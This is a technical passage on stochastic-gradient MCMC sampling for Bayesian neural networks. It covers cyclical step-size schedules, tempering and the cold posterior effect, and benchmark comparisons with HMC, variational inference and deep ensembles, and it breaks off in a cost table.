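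## Cyclical step sizes: reaching several modes in one run

A sampler with small steps rarely leaves the first mode it finds. The cSGLD schedule addresses this problem, which momentum and preconditioning do not solve. Suppose the lowest path between two modes climbs by ΔU. Crossing it under the Langevin equation takes time roughly proportional to exp(ΔU). Each step advances that time by α, so the number of steps is roughly proportional to exp(ΔU)/α, and cutting α tenfold requires ten times as many steps. The exponential is the bigger obstacle in a neural network because U sums the loss over the whole training set. With 50,000 images, a rise of 0.001 in the average loss adds 50 to U, and exp(50) is about 5 × 10²¹.

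In any realistic run, the injected noise would take too long to carry the chain from one mode to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore used large steps at regular intervals to move the chain to a new mode, and small steps in between to sample there.

### The schedule and its two phases

Let K be the total number of steps and M the number of cycles, so that each cycle has ⌈K/M⌉ steps. The step size depends on r_k, the fraction of the current cycle that the chain has completed:

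$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\big[\cos(\pi r_k) + 1\big], \qquad r_k = \frac{\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\lceil K/M\rceil)}{\lceil K/M\rceil}$$

In the exploration phase, while r_k is below a threshold β, the algorithm takes plain gradient steps on small batches, without adding noise or saving networks. The sampling phase begins once r_k reaches β. The algorithm then uses the full SGLD or SGHMC update, which includes noise, and saves networks until the cycle ends. The step size then jumps back to α₀, and the next cycle starts from the final weights of the last one.

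Exploration omits the injected noise. With large steps, the chain's stationary distribution can be far from the posterior, so the weights visited during exploration would be poor samples even with that noise. Zhang and colleagues also found that injecting noise early in training hurt convergence. The chain can still leave a mode without it, because batch noise grows with the step size and long steps overshoot. In a valley of curvature c, any step size above 2/c lands the chain farther from the bottom than it started.

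On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with β = 0.8 and M = 4, so each cycle lasted 50 epochs. The step size started each cycle at α₀ and fell to α₀/2 after 25 epochs and about 0.095α₀ after 40, when they began adding noise. They saved three networks in the last 10 epochs of each cycle, 12 in all. Their α₀ of 0.5 is presumably a learning rate for the average loss, equivalent to 10⁻⁵ in units of α. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they set β to 0.94, which left three epochs per cycle for sampling, at step sizes below 0.9% of α₀.

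The sampling phase on CIFAR-10 accounts for a fifth of the steps but only 1.3% of the summed step size. The three networks from one cycle therefore have little chance to move apart, so most of the ensemble's variety has to come from the restarts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a cycle just long enough for ordinary optimization to come close to a mode. On CIFAR-10, 50 epochs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduce the error to about 5%. The training budget then determines M, and the user tunes β by cross-validation.

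### Weighting the cycles

The cycles may end in modes with very different shares of the posterior. A faithful average would weight cycle m by the posterior probability of the region it explored. Zhang and colleagues estimate this weight from the K_m networks saved in that cycle, using the harmonic mean of their likelihoods:

$$\hat w_m = \left[\frac{1}{K_m}\sum_{j=1}^{K_m}\frac{1}{p(D\mid\theta_j^{(m)})}\right]^{-1}$$

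The computation takes one pass through the training data per saved network, but the estimate is fragile because the network with the lowest likelihood dominates the sum. The formula also measures a region's average likelihood under the prior and ignores the region's volume, although a mode's share of the posterior depends on both.

Zhang and colleagues found that the saved networks had similarly high likelihoods, and they suggest equal weights. But even a difference of 0.001 in average training loss over 50,000 images makes the likelihoods of two cycles differ by a factor of exp(50), and the formula would give nearly all the weight to the one with the lower loss. Equal weights keep every mode in the ensemble, but not in proportion to its posterior probability.

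### What the convergence theorem covers

The bias bound for cSGLD, O(1/(α₀K) + α₀), comes from the sum of the step sizes and the sum of their squares, which over complete cycles are α₀K/2 and 3α₀²K/8. The bias is of order 1/(first sum) + (second sum)/(first sum), which gives 2/(α₀K) + 3α₀/4. The corresponding bound on the mean squared error is O(1/(α₀K) + α₀²). Because the step size returns to α₀ in every cycle, the second term in each bound does not vanish as K grows, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is biased.

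M does not appear in either bound. A single long cycle would also satisfy them, so the theorem is not evidence that restarts help the chain find modes. High barriers between modes would affect the constants hidden by the O notation. The analysis also leaves out the exploration phase because it counts as optimization, not sampling. In the CIFAR-10 runs, that phase took up 80% of the steps and accounted for most of the chain's movement. The case for cyclical steps therefore depends on experiments.

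### Twenty-five Gaussians

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a two-dimensional distribution of 25 equal Gaussian peaks, arranged in a 5 × 5 grid with centres 2 apart. Each peak had a variance of 0.03 in both directions. Every chain ran for 50,000 steps. SGLD used a step size of 0.05k^(−0.55), and cSGLD used 30 cycles with α₀ = 0.09 and β = 1/4. A mode counted as covered if more than 100 samples fell within 0.25 of its centre.

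Over ten runs, a single SGLD chain covered 1.8 modes on average and a single cSGLD chain covered 6.7. With four parallel chains, the averages were 18 for SGLD and 24.4 for cSGLD. The figure of 18 is hard to accept because the paper's plot of four SGLD chains shows only 4 modes, and four chains covering 1.8 modes each would normally reach about 7 at most, so the single-chain comparison is safer evidence.

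cSGLD can escape a peak because of its larger step size. Near the centre of a peak, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the centre by 1 − α/0.03. SGLD's largest step gives a factor of −0.67, so the chain crosses the centre but lands closer to it. With cSGLD's α₀ = 0.09 the factor is −2, so the chain doubles its distance at every step until it leaves the peak. SGLD can leave only if noise carries it over a barrier of about 16 in U, which would take on the order of 100,000 units of time, and its 50,000 shrinking steps add up to about 14.

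### CIFAR and ImageNet

The natural baseline on real images is the snapshot ensemble, an earlier method that uses the same cosine schedule but never adds noise. It keeps one network from the end of each cycle, so it also visits several modes in one run. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with each method and averaged the results over three runs. To make the ordinary samplers competitive, they added no noise during the first 150 epochs and averaged 20 networks from the last 50.

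| Method | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.29% | 23.61% |
| SGLD | 5.20% | 23.23% |
| Snapshot ensemble, SGD | 4.46% | 20.83% |
| cSGLD | 4.29% | 20.55% |
| SGD with momentum | 5.17% | 22.98% |
| SGHMC | 4.93% | 22.60% |
| Snapshot ensemble, SGD with momentum | 4.39% | 20.81% |
| cSGHMC | 4.27% | 20.50% |

On CIFAR-10, sampling around a single mode with SGLD improved on SGD by only 0.09 points. The snapshot ensemble, which injects no noise, improved on SGD by 0.83 points, and cSGLD gained a further 0.17. On CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble improved on SGD by 2.78 points, and cSGLD gained a further 0.28. Most of the benefit therefore came from the restarts. The rest is not clearly due to the noise, since cSGLD averaged 12 networks and the snapshot ensemble only 4.

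The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, for 120 epochs on this much larger set of photographs. For cSGHMC, they used three cycles and saved three networks per cycle. cSGHMC reached a top-1 accuracy of 77.11%, against 77.14% for the snapshot ensemble, 76.27% for SGHMC and 76.05% for SGD with momentum. It also had the lowest negative log-likelihood, 0.888, though the snapshot ensemble was close at 0.894.

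Zhang and colleagues compared the 12 networks saved on CIFAR-100 to check whether the cycles had reached different modes. The networks formed four clusters in weight space, while SGHMC or SGLD networks from an ordinary schedule formed one. Test error rose sharply along the straight line between networks from neighbouring cycles, but not between networks from an ordinary run. This does not prove that the clusters are isolated modes, because a curved path of low loss might still connect them. But the clusters must have made different mistakes, because individual cSGLD networks were less accurate than SGLD networks while the average of the cSGLD networks was more accurate.

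The variety also affected the uncertainty estimates. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and tested it on notMNIST, whose images belong to none of the training classes. The cyclical samplers made fewer confident predictions than the snapshot ensemble or the ordinary samplers.

### Temperature and the cold posterior effect

The algorithm's sampling phase is supposed to target the posterior, but the main neural-network runs targeted a sharper distribution. A *temperature* T changes the target to

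$$p_T(\theta\mid D) \propto \exp\big(-U(\theta)/T\big),$$

and the sampler reaches it by scaling the injected noise to √(2αT). T = 1 gives the posterior, while T = 0 removes the noise and leaves plain optimization, as in the exploration phase. A distribution with T below 1 is a *cold posterior*. It concentrates on low-loss weights as though the dataset contained 1/T copies of every example, with the prior sharpened to match.

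Zhang and colleagues used T ≈ 0.0045 for the neural networks in their main experiments, including the CIFAR runs. This is equivalent to using about 224 copies of each training image and cuts the noise to about 7% of its full size. They took the value from the original work on pSGLD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) report in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the value came from an implementation mistake in that work, and that Zhang and colleagues' first code also tempered the posterior inadvertently. In a revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested seven temperatures between 0 and 1. The lowest error was 4.22% on CIFAR-10, at T = 0.1, and 20.53% on CIFAR-100, at T = 0.01.

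Wenzel and colleagues tested the effect of the temperature T using a cyclical sampler with momentum and a preconditioner. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs in cycles of 50, saved one network at the end of each cycle after epoch 150, and averaged the predictions of the 27 saved networks. At T = 1, the ensemble predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Its accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and it still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best with T between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

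This result threatened the case for accurate sampling, since a better approximation to a poor target would not help. Wenzel and colleagues first looked for faults in the sampler. Its momenta and gradients had the statistics expected from theory, and its predictions agreed with HMC's on small synthetic problems. The best temperature stayed below 1 for all batch sizes tested, from 32 to 256. They also extrapolated to an infinitely large ensemble, which still performed poorly at T = 1, so the cause was not too few samples.

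They then suspected the prior. When they drew ResNet-20 weights from the standard Gaussian prior, each random network assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and they left the cause open.

Later work emphasized data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran full-batch HMC without augmentation. They found little evidence of a cold posterior effect and called it largely an artifact of augmentation. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explained the connection. If each image has A possible versions, the average gradient is that of the mean log-likelihood over those versions,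 which amounts to raising each version's likelihood to the power 1/A. The network has to fit all A versions, but together they count as one observation. This makes the posterior underconfident about the training labels, and a temperature below 1 offsets the underconfidence.

Data augmentation cannot explain every case, because Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network was trained without it and still performed better at temperatures below 1. Kapoor and colleagues point out that HMC showed no such effect on the same task, which leaves the sampler and the choice of prior as possible causes there.

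The other main explanation concerns the likelihood. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that common priors greatly overestimate the noise in the very reliable labels of datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated this with a uniform prior over all possible class probabilities for an image with C classes. After one label is observed, its expected probability is only 2/(C + 1), which is 18% for 10 classes and 2% for 100. One label is therefore weak evidence under this prior, although the prior over weights changes these figures in a real network.

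Tempering makes the label count 1/T times, which raises the expected probability to (1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T). At the best temperatures in Zhang and colleagues' test, this gives 55% for CIFAR-10 and 51% for CIFAR-100. These values may be close only by chance, since the set of temperatures was coarse, but the formula explains why more classes would call for a colder posterior. Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the usual likelihood with one that has an explicit setting for label noise. At T = 1, this likelihood performed as well as or better than tempering, even with augmentation.

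In 2026, Sommer and Rügamer adopted both explanations and concluded that the posterior is not a flawed target. On this view, tempering compensates for a likelihood that misstates how reliable the labels are. Tempering also makes the sampled networks disagree less, so an uncertainty estimate from an SG-MCMC ensemble is hard to interpret unless the temperature is known.

### One long run or several chains

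Parallel chains are an alternative to restarts, since each chain can start from different random weights and settle in its own mode. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at several budgets. The table gives their test errors for SGLD with cyclical and decreasing schedules.

| Schedule | Chains × epochs | Total epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical | 1 × 200 | 200 | 4.29% | 20.55% |
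| Decreasing | 4 × 100 | 400 | 5.11% | 21.16% |
| Decreasing | 4 × 200 | 800 | 4.15% | 20.29% |
| Cyclical | 4 × 200 | 800 | 4.09% | 19.37% |

The single cyclical run used half the computation of the four short chains and still beat them, because each new cycle starts from a trained network while every parallel chain starts from scratch. The gap widened when both methods had only 200 epochs in total. On CIFAR-10, two parallel chains of 100 epochs had an error of 5.49% and five chains of 40 epochs had 7.38%, compared with 4.27% and 4.33% for cyclical runs with two and five cycles.

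Four full-length chains did slightly better than the single cyclical run, at four times the computation. On four machines, they would finish in about the same time as the cyclical run, because each chain also takes 200 epochs. The cycles within a cyclical run cannot run in parallel, because each one starts from the weights of the one before.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue for running chains in parallel. They argue that sequential exploration, such as with cyclical step sizes, becomes less efficient as the number of weights grows, because successive samples are more strongly correlated. They propose first training several networks with an ordinary optimizer, as for a deep ensemble, and then starting a sampling chain from each one. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes the same two-stage method under the name Bayesian deep ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer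 estimate that sampling takes about as long as the optimization before it. If so, ten chains need roughly 20 times the computation of training one network, but only twice the time if ten machines are available.

Sommer and colleagues similarly argue that pSMILE's randomly varying step size makes the sampler more robust and broadens its exploration. They describe its parallel chains as running cSGLD's cycles side by side. Each chain follows a different path because the step size varies at random and shrinks only on average.

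A single chain does not always get stuck, as HMC shows. Izmailov and colleagues found that two or three HMC chains did only slightly better than one with the same total computation. Separate chains agreed closely, by a standard convergence measure, on about 91% of the class probabilities for CIFAR-10 test images, even though some of their weights differed greatly. But these chains used tens of thousands of full-data gradients for each sample and ran on hundreds of processors. An SG-MCMC chain with an ordinary amount of training moves a much shorter distance, and with that much training, Zhang and colleagues' standard SGLD samples all stayed in one cluster.

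## How sampled ensembles compare with HMC, variational inference and deep ensembles

A sampled ensemble can misrepresent the true posterior, predict poorly, or take too much computation, and these problems can occur separately. An ensemble that reproduces the posterior exactly will still predict badly wherever the posterior does, and a crude approximation sometimes predicts better than an accurate one. Published rankings of SG-MCMC, variational inference and deep ensembles disagree partly because they are based on different criteria.

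### Measures of closeness and of predictive quality

Closeness to the posterior needs a reference, usually HMC. *Agreement* is the share of test inputs for which a method and the reference give the highest probability to the same class. *Total variation* compares all the probabilities. For n test inputs, with p̂ the reference's predictive average and p the method's,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{c}\big|\hat p(c\mid x_i)-p(c\mid x_i)\big|,$$

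which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1. Suppose HMC gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A method that gives 0.9 and 0.1 agrees on the class, but its total variation is 0.3. A method that gives 0.48 and 0.52 disagrees on the class, with a total variation of only 0.12. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently.

Predictive quality needs only the correct labels. The *log predictive density* is

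$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_s)\Big),$$

and higher is better. It is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed. For a classifier, its exponential is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct classes.

*Expected calibration error* measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The calculation sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model gives 1,000 images about 80% confidence and gets 750 of them right, that bin has a gap of 5 percentage points. A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives every class a probability of 10% has no calibration error.

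None of the quality measures can be used to judge how close a method comes to the true posterior. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan et al., 2019) showed this with a curve-fitting problem that had no training points between −1 and 1. HMC's uncertainty widened across the gap, as it should under the chosen prior. Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximate method, gave the same average curve with far less uncertainty. It still had the better test log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC, because the true curve happened to run through its narrow uncertainty band.

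For a second problem, Yao and colleagues chose data that suited the prior, so that a good score would be better evidence of a good approximation. Only two training points fell in the middle third of the range. They ran ten methods on a network with 50 hidden units and recorded how often the true value fell inside each method's 95% interval.

| Method | Test log-likelihood | Share inside 95% interval | Average interval width |
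|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| SGLD | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Deep ensemble | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| VI, independent Gaussians | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |

Yao and colleagues judged from plots that SGHMC was the most similar to HMC and that SGLD drastically underestimated the uncertainty. The interval widths do not fully support this judgement. SGHMC's intervals were 46% wider than HMC's, while SGLD's were 23% narrower. Finite steps and batch noise produce too much spread, so they do not explain SGLD's narrow intervals. The SGLD chain probably had not travelled far enough to find the full range of curves that fit the data.

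### The HMC benchmark of 2021

Izmailov and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 at T = 1. To suit the sampler, they changed the network's normalization and activation function. Batch normalization makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, which complicates the likelihood, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also chose a smooth activation function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate. They trained without data augmentation on 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, which divide evenly among 512 processors. Accuracies near 90% are therefore normal in this benchmark, whereas the larger networks trained with augmentation in the cyclical experiments reached about 95%.

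The length of each HMC trajectory determines how far apart successive samples are. On a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the trajectory oscillates with period 2πσ. After a quarter of a period, πσ/2, its position depends only on the fresh random momentum, not on where it started. Izmailov and colleagues used this length with the prior's σ, because most weights had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. Their prior variance of 1/5 gives a length of about 0.70, so with a step size of 10⁻⁵, each sample took 70,248 full-batch leapfrog steps.

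Longer steps would have reduced the computation, but the acceptance rate fell quickly. In a trial run, it was 72% at a step size of 10⁻⁵, 46% at 5×10⁻⁵ and 12.5% at 5×10⁻⁴. At the chosen setting, one sample took about an hour on the 512 processors. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Altogether, this took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

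They then measured how close the practical methods came, on the normal test images and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% | 86.00% | 0.133 |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% | 72.01% | 0.334 |
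| VI, independent Gaussians | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% | 75.47% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% | 79.29% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 | 78.80% | 77.99% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 | 78.20% | 78.98% | 0.203 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 | 76.43% | 80.93% | 0.194 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 | 73.42% | 79.65% | 0.205 |

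The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two. This comparison gives a realistic ceiling, since even separate HMC chains predicted different classes for 6% of the normal test images and 14% of the corrupted ones.

Cyclical SGHMC came closest to HMC on all four measures. It closed 84% of the gap between the single SGD network's agreement with HMC and HMC's agreement with itself on normal images, and 64% on corrupted ones. Plain SGLD and SGHMC were somewhat farther from HMC. VI was the farthest of the averaging methods on every measure, as expected, because it uses a single Gaussian centred on one trained network.

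A sampler's accuracy does not show how close it is to HMC. The preconditioned sampler was almost two percentage points less accurate than SGLD on normal images, but its total variation distance from HMC was nearly the same as SGLD's.

### Deep ensembles as posterior approximations

A deep ensemble does not attempt to sample the posterior, so its closeness to HMC is the benchmark's most surprising result. Izmailov and colleagues somewhat overstate it when they write that deep ensembles beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for CIFAR-10. In their own figures, the total variation from HMC is 0.115 for deep ensembles, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC, where lower is closer. The ensemble leads both samplers only on agreement for corrupted images, and its 0.31-point margin over SGHMC is barely larger than the variation between runs. On this evidence, deep ensembles are about as close to HMC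 as SGLD is, and much closer than VI.

The most likely reason is that the ensemble's 50 networks started from 50 different points and settled in different modes. Networks in different modes make similar predictions where the training data constrain them and different predictions elsewhere, and much of the variation in HMC's predictions may follow the same pattern. A single SGLD chain with a small constant step stays near one mode. This would explain why the ensemble's advantage appeared on corrupted images, which lie farther from the training data. It would also explain why the cyclical sampler, which also visits several modes, agreed with HMC more often than either the ensemble or the single chain. Izmailov and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

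The deep ensemble's weakness was that its predictions were more confident than HMC's, which increases the total variation between them even when both choose the same class. SGLD was slightly less confident than HMC, as expected from its finite steps and batch noise, and the preconditioned cyclical sampler was slightly more confident. Both matched HMC's distribution of predictive entropies better than the deep ensemble did.

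Being close to HMC did not give the best calibration, though. All the methods except the single SGD network were underconfident: they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Deep ensembles and VI had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy. HMC did better on the other measures, with the highest accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. The individual networks it sampled were often badly overconfident. On some test images, the probability they gave the correct class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and only the average across samples was sensible.

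The training budgets in this benchmark were unequal but did not favour the samplers. The deep ensemble took 25,000 epochs in total and an SGLD chain took 10,000. VI took only 800, including the 500 that produced its starting network, but a longer run could not have given it a second mode. Izmailov and colleagues tuned every method for accuracy on validation images, not closeness to HMC, and tried five to seven step sizes for each. A sampler tuned to match HMC might have come closer.

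### Why HMC failed on corrupted images

On corrupted images, HMC's accuracy was 70.91%, about the same as a single SGD network's and almost 8 percentage points below SGLD's. For most types of corruption, the ensemble of 720 HMC networks was less accurate than the single SGD network.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the individual samples. SGD minimizes the loss, whereas HMC at T = 1 mostly samples weights with a higher loss, because there are vastly more of them and together they hold most of the posterior probability. Each HMC network is therefore worse than an SGD network. On normal images, the HMC networks' errors differ enough that averaging more than makes up for this, but on corrupted images the individual networks deteriorate too much for averaging to compensate.

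They reproduced the effect on MNIST with a small fully connected network and random noise added to the test images. At a noise level of 3, the SGD network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, compared with about 20% for a single HMC sample. Lowering the temperature to 0.001, which confines HMC to low-loss weights like those SGD finds, closed the gap, but changing the width of the prior did not. They expected a low temperature to help on CIFAR-10-C too, but did not try it.

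The benchmark's SG-MCMC results fit this account. Among the SG-MCMC methods, SGLD had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest agreement with HMC. Cyclical SGHMC had the highest agreement with HMC but was 2.4 points less accurate than SGLD. On corrupted images, a method that approximates HMC more closely also reproduces more of its mistakes. Many papers have cited good results on corrupted images as evidence for Bayesian methods, but those results may come from a poor approximation to the posterior. They also don't imply resistance to attack, because these corruptions are not designed to exploit the model's weaknesses.

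### Conflicting comparisons from 2025 and 2026

SGLD is a weak baseline in one recent set of results and part of the best available family of methods in another. Both sets use similar kinds of networks, so the difference must come largely from how the researchers ran the experiments.

In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) proposed a new form of variational inference. The weights of a large network can change in many directions without changing the loss on any training example. VIKING uses a Gaussian with one variance for those directions and another for the directions that do change the loss, so it captures correlations that independent Gaussians miss. Fadel and colleagues compared it with SGLD and with a deep ensemble of five networks.

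| Dataset | One network | VIKING | SGLD | Deep ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 88.3% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.7% | 96.0% | 69.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 87.7% | 49.5% | 91.9% |

SGLD was competitive with the other methods on the two easy datasets. On FashionMNIST it had the best log-likelihood and the lowest calibration error of all the methods, 0.026 against 0.075 for VIKING. It performed badly on CIFAR-10, where its negative log-likelihood was 2.409, worse than the 2.303 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

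The collapse reflects how short the run was. Fadel and colleagues ran SGLD for 300 epochs, treating the first 50 as burn-in and then saving a network every 50 epochs, for a total of five. Izmailov and colleagues, whose code they used, had run each chain for 10,000 epochs and saved 900 networks, and their SGLD reached 89.3% on the same dataset. Fadel and colleagues wanted to match VIKING's computation, and they say the budget was probably too small for the harder datasets. The result shows that SGLD is a poor choice for someone with 300 epochs and an untrained network, but not that its samples are worse than VIKING's once the chain has converged.

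VIKING was also tuned over more combinations of settings than IVON, the leading older VI method (72 versus 12). Fadel and colleagues report that SGLD had a tuning budget similar to VIKING's.

The claim that VIKING is better calibrated than deep ensembles should also be treated with caution. The reported negative log-likelihood on FashionMNIST is 0.410 for a single network and 0.670 for the ensemble. Because the logarithm is concave, averaging the members' probabilities can never give a worse score than the average of the members' own scores. Either the ensemble's five networks were on average much worse than the single one, or the 0.670 was not computed from averaged probabilities.

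Sommer and Rügamer reach the opposite verdict on sampling. Their case rests on four experiments with larger networks.

| Network | Weights sampled | Test | Baseline | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10, log predictive density | −0.30, deep ensemble | −0.26, pSMILE |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette, log predictive density | −0.99, deep ensemble | −0.77, pSMILE |
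| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood | 0.56, weight averaging | 0.31, SMS-UBU |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text, score out of 1 | 0.80, SGD | 0.95, SGHMC |

The first two results come from Sommer and colleagues, who designed pSMILE and ran the competing methods themselves. On the ResNet-18, the deep ensemble's density corresponds to a typical probability of 74% for the correct class, and pSMILE's to 77%. The gain does not depend on using pSMILE, since cSGLD had a density of −0.258 and pSMILE −0.260, a difference well within the variation between runs. SGHMC did worse, at −0.291. All three samplers were also more accurate than the deep ensemble, at 91.0% to 91.4% against 90.0%.

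The comparison favored the samplers, however. The deep ensemble averaged eight networks, while each sampler averaged 800, with 100 saved from each of eight chains. Each chain also trained on 15,000 extra batches of 512 images, roughly 150 epochs, after the training that produced its starting point. A deep ensemble of perhaps twice the size would have made the comparison fairer. The HMC benchmark is better evidence on this point, because SGLD beat the deep ensemble there by 0.8 points of accuracy with less than half the training.

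Imagenette is a small set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. On this dataset, sampling considerably improved the vision transformer's log predictive density, raising the typical probability of the correct class from 37% to 46%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.3% for pSMILE, 76.9% for the deep ensemble, 76.4% for cSGLD and 75.8% for SGHMC. Sampling mainly improved how the models spread probability across the classes.

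The other two experiments have weaker baselines. In the experiment by Paulin and colleagues, which used 73 million weights, the baseline is a single network whose weights are averaged over one training run. The sampled ensemble benefits from averaging predictions, but so would even a small deep ensemble. The baseline's negative log-likelihood of 0.56 is also far worse than the 0.30 of the deep ensemble of ResNet-18s, each with less than a sixth as many weights, though the training conditions may have differed. Sommer and Rügamer list only ordinary SGD as a baseline for the Llama 3 experiment by Duffield and colleagues. SGHMC made the fine-tuned language model better at recognizing unfamiliar text but raised its loss on English from 4.20 to 4.40.

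Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling outperformed VI on the ResNet-18. Sommer and colleagues tuned the samplers over step sizes spanning five to six orders of magnitude, but ran IVON, the VI method, with settings taken from its public code's defaults and its developers' suggestions. That is reasonable when using someone else's method, but it left the samplers better tuned.

Sommer and Rügamer also cite a small regression problem, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, in which one chain of 1,000 samples matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and finished sooner. That chain used full-batch gradients, so the result may not carry over to SG-MCMC. On the same problem, with a network of about 700 weights, Sommer and colleagues compared several samplers with a full-batch one, which had a log predictive density of 0.665 (the log can be positive because the density of a continuous quantity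 can exceed 1). SGHMC scored −0.176 with the same number of steps and 0.177 with the same number of passes through the data. The rescaled microcanonical sampler, without its step-size tuning, scored 0.438 and 0.633 in the same two comparisons. On this problem, SGHMC therefore lost a large part of the benefit of sampling by using small batches, even with the same number of passes through the data.

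In these comparisons, SG-MCMC matches or slightly beats deep ensembles on accuracy and usually gives better probabilities, provided its chains run long enough or start from trained networks. If the chains start from scratch and run only briefly, a few independently trained networks are the better choice.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns one of its ten classes to any image, even a photograph of a house number. Ideally, it would be more uncertain about such unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier is more uncertain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar input than about a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

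Izmailov and colleagues tested HMC this way, measuring confidence by the probability of the predicted class. They compared it with a deep ensemble and two methods built for the task, ODIN and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

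HMC did about as well as ODIN at detecting CIFAR-100 images, which look much like the training images. It scored barely higher on house numbers, which look nothing like the training images and which both specialized methods detected easily. In both cases, accurate posterior sampling improved only slightly on a deep ensemble. The posterior describes uncertainty about which weights fit the training data, and networks that fit the data equally well can all be confident about the same strange image.

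Evidence for SG-MCMC itself is weaker. The cyclical samplers were less confident on notMNIST than the snapshot ensemble, but when Palacci and Hess used the same dataset, training without injected noise did about as well as their versions of SGLD. The SGLD chains were short and poorly mixed, so their samples may have captured little posterior uncertainty. Fadel and colleagues left SGLD out of their detection tests. The Llama 3 result is the most favourable to SG-MCMC, but its baseline was a model trained by ordinary SGD, so it does not separate the benefit of posterior sampling from that of averaging.

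### Training, storage and prediction costs

The number of saved networks matters more after training than during it. Each ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, which take up about 45 megabytes at the usual four bytes per weight. A deep ensemble of eight takes up 0.36 gigabytes, while the 800 networks from eight sampling chains take up 36 gigabytes. Every prediction also requires 800 forward passes instead of eight, unless the user thins the samples or distils them into one network. Sommer and Rügamer regard the compute needed for prediction as the main practical obstacle now that the compute needed for sampling is manageable.

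One suggestion for language models is to sample only a small set of added or selected weights and keep the rest fixed. The samples then share most of their weights, which saves storage, but they capture uncertainty only about the weights that are sampled.

The HMC benchmark has the most consistent compute and memory figures, because Izmailov and colleagues used one dataset and one architecture throughout. In the table, each of their repeated runs counts as a single chain, each HMC leapfrog step counts as one epoch, and VI counts as two copies of the weights.

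| Method | Training epochs | Copies of weights stored | Forward passes per prediction | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 500 | 1 | 1 | 16.6% |
| VI, independent Gaussians | 800 | 2 | 50 | 13.6% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 50 | 50 | 11.5% |
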